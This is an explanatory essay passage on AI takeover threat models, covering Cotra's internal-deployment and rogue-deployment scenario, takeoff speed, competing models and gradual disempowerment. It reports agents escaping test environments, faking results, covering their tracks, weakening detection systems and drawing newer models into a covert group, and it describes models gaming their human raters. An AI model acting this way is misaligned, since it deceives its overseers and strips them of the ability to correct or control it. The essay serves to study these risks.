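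Cotra made a similar point in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, saying that danger "could manifest from purely internal deployment". A company could use an agent that was good enough at AI research to move much faster internally, and other dangerous abilities might then arrive sooner than outsiders expected. She thought there might be only about 12 months between the automation of AI research and superintelligence that nobody could control.

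This is consistent with her 2022 scenario, which puts the loss of control after deployment, because deployment in that scenario never required customers. Alex's copies begin with research that matters to Magma's own business, including better chips, robots and software for training AI. The "virtual civilization" that people can no longer follow is in Magma's data centre.

In 2022 she imagined the copies sending out payments, emails and orders for chemicals. A model used only inside a company might have no such contact with the outside world, which would leave it fewer ways to seize power directly. But copies that write the company's training and monitoring software could influence the next model without contacting anyone outside, and the company might later give that model the access they lacked.

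Agents that AI companies use internally already misbehave on a smaller scale. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR report from May 2026 on agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, faked results and attempts to cover their tracks. We can't tell how common this is without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, but the incidents show that the problem is not confined to OpenAI or to one unusual test.

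*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), which Cotra wrote after investigating the attack, describes how a takeover might start inside an AI company. The scenario begins with a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run covertly and persistently on the company's own computers. They weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw newer, more capable models into their group. As the company hands over more of its work, the group gains control of the company and of future AI development. By then, governments and militaries may depend on the company's AI, which would give the group a route to physical power.

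Cotra expects frontier agents to be capable of the first step, setting up a rogue deployment, within about six months, though she is not predicting a takeover by then. She also says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover. That is hard to evaluate because nobody has a way to measure the distance, and the July agents showed no plan to stay hidden inside OpenAI permanently. Her sequence also depends on the company continuing to give its agents more work and authority, so people could interrupt it well before governments became dependent.

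Outsiders might not know there was anything to interrupt. Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, instead of waiting for a product launch. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a report tied to a launch would not have covered the model.

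## Whether gradual adoption preserves control or erodes it

Cotra expected AI to arrive more gradually than in the story of Magma. If she was right, people may have years to find and fix problems, and many different models may share the work that Alex does alone. But people may also gradually hand over so many tasks and decisions that they lose control, even if no AI system seizes it.

### The case that adoption is slow

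The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of the reassuring view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they think AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution. They mean that it will change the economy in the way earlier technologies did, at a pace that people and institutions set. Narayanan developed the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML. He divides the process into four stages:

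- *Methods.* Developers make models more capable.
- *Products.* Companies build something usable on top of the models, such as a coding agent.
- *Early adoption.* People try the products and learn which uses work.
- *Adaptation.* Organisations, jobs and laws change to suit the technology.

Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has barely started, even among programmers. His main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which didn't work. They took 40 years to develop a better arrangement, bringing power to wherever they needed it and rebuilding the factory around the assembly line.

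Narayanan thinks users have good reasons to adopt agents slowly. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose steeply but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but it would have to check everything the second one did. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and working autonomously.

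Speeding up one task may also do little to speed up the whole job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering to begin with. Even if AI did that third instantly, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

Business surveys partly support him. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

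A rise from 27% to 40% in a year is not slow compared with the electrification of factories, though it applies to large firms at an early stage of use. Neither survey measures how much authority firms have given to AI. In the Census figures, a firm counts as an adopter whether it uses a chatbot to draft letters or lets agents choose its suppliers.

### The exception for self-improving AI

Narayanan says his framework holds unless a discontinuity makes AI's effects very different from those of past technologies. His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He takes this possibility seriously but thinks people read too much into it. A company might use the phrase for a system that automatically tries small changes to a model's design and keeps the ones that help. Such a system would not come close to replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers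 whose ideas now contribute to AI.

He also denies that self-improvement would quickly lead to humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence, because many of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. Clinical trials of a new treatment, for example, often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to abolish most jobs or cure cancer soon after it can improve itself. It is a weaker reply to Cotra, because the copies in her scenario could take over Magma's research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. AI companies also adopt their own products much faster than anyone else, as Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its research suggest. Copies could therefore be doing most of the work inside an AI company while most American firms still used no AI.

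In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that slow adoption supports their view of the labour market, and that their argument about misuse is separate. They don't rely on slow adoption to make AI safe. They want *resilience*, meaning defences spread across society, because attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands depend on a single chokepoint.

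*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, traces the main disagreement about loss of control to the step from capability to power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will become powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions decide how much power it gets. Narayanan says that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were aligned. He thinks people can prevent it, but only through hard political work, so his optimism depends on people refusing to hand over that power.

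*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it adequately without aligning it. Cotra's scenario especially challenges the second claim, because an unaligned model that plays the training game gives its operators good reasons to trust it with more responsibility.

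### Many models that check one another

Gradual development would probably produce many capable models instead of one, and Cotra allowed that the others might help people supervise Alex.

The models might be specialised. Cotra mentions Eric Drexler's proposal for Comprehensive AI Services, which would spread the work over many systems, none of which could plan well outside its own field. A system that could design chips but not manage people or money would have much more trouble planning a takeover. But so far OpenAI and Anthropic have automated their research largely with general agents, because one agent that can read papers, write code and run experiments is more convenient than three specialised ones.

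Competing general models could still expose one another, depending on why models become misaligned. Suppose five companies each have a model with a 60% chance of hiding a disposition to seize control. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five models have the disposition is 0.6^5, or about 8%. That leaves about a 92% chance that at least one model is honest and could report the others.

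But the companies may train their models in much the same way. Let q be the probability that the shared method gives every model the disposition, and e the probability that any one model develops it if the method doesn't. The chance that all n models have it is

q + (1 − q)·e^n

Suppose there is a 50% chance (q) that a fault in the shared training method makes every company's model dangerous, and otherwise a 20% chance (e) for each company that an accident in its own training does so. Each model then has a 60% chance of being dangerous, and the chance that all five are is just over 50%. Adding more companies would barely reduce it. Competition therefore protects well against accidents in one company's training but poorly against a fault in the method they all use. Cotra's inequality about the training game describes a fault in the shared method, since it applies to any company that trains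 mainly on human judgement.

An honest model also needs access to what the other models are doing. Magma is unlikely to let a competitor's model read its private code, and if its own staff can't follow Alex's work, they may not be able to tell which of two disagreeing models is right. Competing systems have more to observe outside the company. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents with the help of AI because the agents had attacked systems that Hugging Face was defending.

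*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the older model might help people make the newer one safe, as GPT-5 might help align GPT-6. A sudden jump in capability would make this harder because the older model would be further behind the new one. The approach works only if the first helper is trustworthy, because a dangerous one could pass on its own aims.

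### How continuous progress can still be fast

Gradual change should also let people learn from early failures. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to the kind of test in which the agents had escaped, and it might not have done so without the attack. But learning takes time, and abilities can rise very quickly even when they rise smoothly.

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might progress, wrote in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a 2023 post in Cotra's newsletter, that he expected no break in the trend of AI progress. But he expected the trend to become much steeper once AI matched expert researchers, because its developer could run so many copies.

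His calculation starts with GPT-4, which he assumed had taken 3 × 10^25 operations to train over four months, or about 3 × 10^18 a second. At 10^12 operations per token, the same chips could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens a second each. He then imagined two further generations, each with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Each would need a hundred times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run, so the number of tasks would rise tenfold each time, to 30 million. If OpenAI had 300 researchers working on capabilities, and a copy did as much in a tenth of a second as one of them, its research workforce would grow by a factor of

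30,000,000 ÷ 300 = 100,000

The calculation illustrates what scaling could do, but real models have not followed it closely. Epoch AI's guess at the size of GPT-5 is less than a tenth of what Davidson's assumptions imply. Progress also would not become 100,000 times faster, because the copies would still have to share chips for experiments. Davidson acknowledged that the effect was hard to know, but his best guess was that AI would take less than a year to go from expert level in AI research to being able to overthrow humanity easily.

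He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had found steady progress reassuring and imagined AI reaching the level of a human genius in the 2030s and becoming able to destroy the world in the 2040s. Alexander later reviewed Davidson's longer report in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, where he compared AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. He summarised Davidson as forecasting that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and then less than a year to become significantly superhuman.

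Davidson and Narayanan could both be right, because Davidson's percentages measure the jobs that AI *can* do, while Narayanan is writing about the jobs that people give it. If AI abilities rose in three years and adoption took thirty, the most capable systems would spend most of that time doing a small part of what they could. That would limit their access to money and machinery. Society would also gain little practical experience of them before they became very powerful, and most of that experience would be inside AI companies.

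The faster AI advances, the less time people have to learn from each stage. If there were ten recognisable stages between AI that matches human researchers and AI that can overpower humanity, each would last a year in a ten-year transition but about 36 days in a one-year transition. OpenAI took 54 days from its agents' first unauthorised internet access to recognise what was happening. At the faster pace, AI would have moved on to the next stage before the company understood a failure in the current one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same general point about law and politics, where human institutions would have no time for slow trial and error.

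In 2022, Cotra was not convinced that a gradual transition would be much safer. She noted that earlier models would already have sped up research by the time a model like Alex arrived. She and her colleagues expected the gap between deploying millions of copies and having the technology for a galaxy-scale civilisation to be more like two to five years than ten or more, unless people deliberately slowed things down.

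By October 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, she was arguing for better early warning systems and a plan to redirect AI labour towards solving the problems that AI creates. If copies of a model can greatly speed up research, they might speed up safety research too. A company would have to stop them spending all their time on making better AI, and would need a way to check their safety research.

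### What is left of the 2022 argument

Cotra's claim about training doesn't depend on having a single model or a deployment date. A model trained on human judgement can score higher by exploiting its raters' mistakes, however many other models are in use. The failure of human checks doesn't depend on those conditions either, since human review also declined at the software company that He and colleagues studied, which adopted AI over many months.

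Training could shift towards rewarding results earlier if adoption were gradual. Alex first learns in a laboratory, but gradually adopted models would learn for years from their predecessors' work in the outside world, so measured results could shape them from the start.

The takeover itself becomes harder because models from competing companies, unlike copies of Alex, would have to find one another and agree on how to divide what they gained. Each might also do better by reporting the others to people. Carlsmith's coordinated and correlated takeover scenarios show that humans could still lose control, but not by Cotra's simplest route.

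A gradual transition also removes the sharp change in Alex's situation at deployment. Each new model gets only a little more access than the last, so its tests should resemble its later use more closely. The disadvantage is that nobody has to make one big decision. Suppose a company releases twelve models, and each release has a 2% chance of causing an irrecoverable failure if none has happened before. The company might accept a 2% risk every time, although the total risk is about 22%. Magma, by contrast, has to decide once whether to run a million copies of Alex, which at least gives its staff and the government an obvious chance to object.

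### How influence could drain away without a coup

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a slower kind of failure. In its first half, AI helps society achieve what can be measured, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper, much more than what people want, such as safety or effective control over their resources. Human reasoning gradually loses influence to systems trained on the measures. The second half involves AI systems that seek influence. They behave well while that serves them, and people eventually cannot recover when many of these systems fail together.

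*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI systems never coordinated to take power. The paper observes that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, partly because of deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate.

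The mechanism is clearest in the economy. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People spend their earnings on things they want, which gives companies a reason to make those things. If AI does the work instead, by default the money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

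Kulveit and colleagues think firms will adopt AI under pressure from competitors. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Taxes and regulation may also favour AI, because employers pay taxes on human workers and have to meet wage and safety standards that don't apply to software. Expectations can also hasten automation, because students and employers who think AI will soon do a job invest less in training for it, which leaves fewer capable people to compete with the AI.

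The group distinguishes *relative disempowerment*, in which people remain rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The figures below are invented for a case in which people now spend half their money on things that depend heavily on land and energy, and AI firms later bid up the price of those things.

| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
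|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People's spending | 70 | 140 | 140 |
| Share of output that people's spending directs | 70% | 14% | 14% |
| Price of goods that depend on land and energy | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of what people buy today | 70 | 70 | 175 |

In the middle column, people can buy twice as much as today, so they may see nothing wrong, although they direct a much smaller part of the economy. In the last column, they have the same income, but it covers only 80% of what they used to buy.

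A similar change could happen in the state. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to represent their citizens than governments that depend on citizens' labour. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* and former team lead at Anthropic, expanded on this in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He thinks Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed educated workers and soldiers. He expects that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, governments would find today's freedoms too disruptive and restrict them.

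Culture could also change as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and exchange some content only with each other. Duvenaud worries that ideas could then spread because they suit AI systems, even if they harm people.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation would have more money to spend on lobbying and persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its operator wants is not enough to preserve human control. A perfectly obedient system could help a manager replace her staff, and she might have to use it because her competitors did.

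### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In the interview, Wiblin objected that if people own the AI systems, the profits go to people, who should end up richer and more powerful. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power also became figureheads. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small share of the income forever.

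The historical comparison misses an important difference. The aristocrats lost ground to manufacturers and merchants, who wanted wealth for themselves, but AI systems that really served their owners would not compete with them for wealth. The more direct danger would then be that a few owners became overwhelmingly powerful. That would be terrible for everyone else, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

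A contribution to *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, develops this objection by arguing that if AI systems are aligned with any people at all, they will compete on those people's behalf and pass on whatever surplus they produce. On this view, gradual disempowerment can explain how people end up with nothing only if competition uses up the whole surplus, the systems are misaligned after all, or competition does irreversible damage early on, for example by making the Earth uninhabitable.

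The surplus might disappear if owners who spent some of it grew their wealth more slowly than those who reinvested everything. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth that can earn 30% a year. One spends a third of the return, so her wealth grows by 20% a year, and the other reinvests it all. After 50 years, the second has about 55 times as much as the first, but the first is still about 9,000 times richer than when she started. She loses nearly all her relative influence but still lives in luxury, unless the other owner can take her property or outbid her for something she needs. Duvenaud expects scarcity of land or energy to eventually create this kind of competition, though perhaps after a long period in which people lived very well.

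Narayanan's evidence concerns an earlier step, the claim that AI will replace human labour. He points out that employment of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that they would be practically extinct within five years. Translators' employment has stayed roughly stable, although AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. When a task becomes cheaper, people often want more of it, and some of the extra work still needs a person. If this continued, states and companies would still need people, and the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not start.

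Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones, because AI might do nearly all cognitive work better than people. The examples of radiologists and translators can't settle this, because both jobs still include tasks that AI does badly. Labour's share of national income would be a better guide than employment. If it stayed near 60% as AI spread, people would still be earning much of the economy's income through work. A long fall would support their argument, although they don't estimate how far the share would have to fall before people lost political influence.

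Narayanan agrees with them about one danger. He warns against using agents as "black boxes" that people never look inside, and describes a "dependence spiral" in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and then lose what little skill they had. He recommends learning a task before using AI for it, and spends about ten hours a week on learning. That is easier for a professor than for an employee whose manager counts finished tasks.

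### Whether control is lost at any single moment

Takeover stories have a moment when people try to stop the AI and fail. Gradual disempowerment may have no event like that, but people could still pass a point after which they can't recover. Suppose people control 90% of the influence needed to change how society uses AI, and this falls by 5 percentage points a year. Reversing course takes 20% of that influence at first, because few people rely on AI, but the requirement rises by 5 points a year as dependence grows. After t years people can still reverse course if

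90 − 5t > 20 + 5t

This is true until year 7. Nothing noticeable has to happen that year. Shops stay open and elections take place as usual, and if living standards are rising, most people may be pleased. If they decide in year 10 to change course, they will have 40% of the influence when they need 70%.

Influence has several parts, and people could lose them at different times. In year 3, they might stop understanding how AI systems allocate investment. In year 6, they might lose the ability to correct those systems, but in year 9 they might still be able to shut some of them down. People could also slow or reverse this loss by passing laws or keeping certain jobs for people, so a date calculated from current trends would only be an estimate.

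The gradual and sudden accounts are also compatible. Duvenaud thinks people will most likely become partly disempowered, and then an alignment failure or a faster takeover will complete the process. In the example, people would appear to lose control during an attempted coup in year 9, but they would have been unable to change course since year 7.
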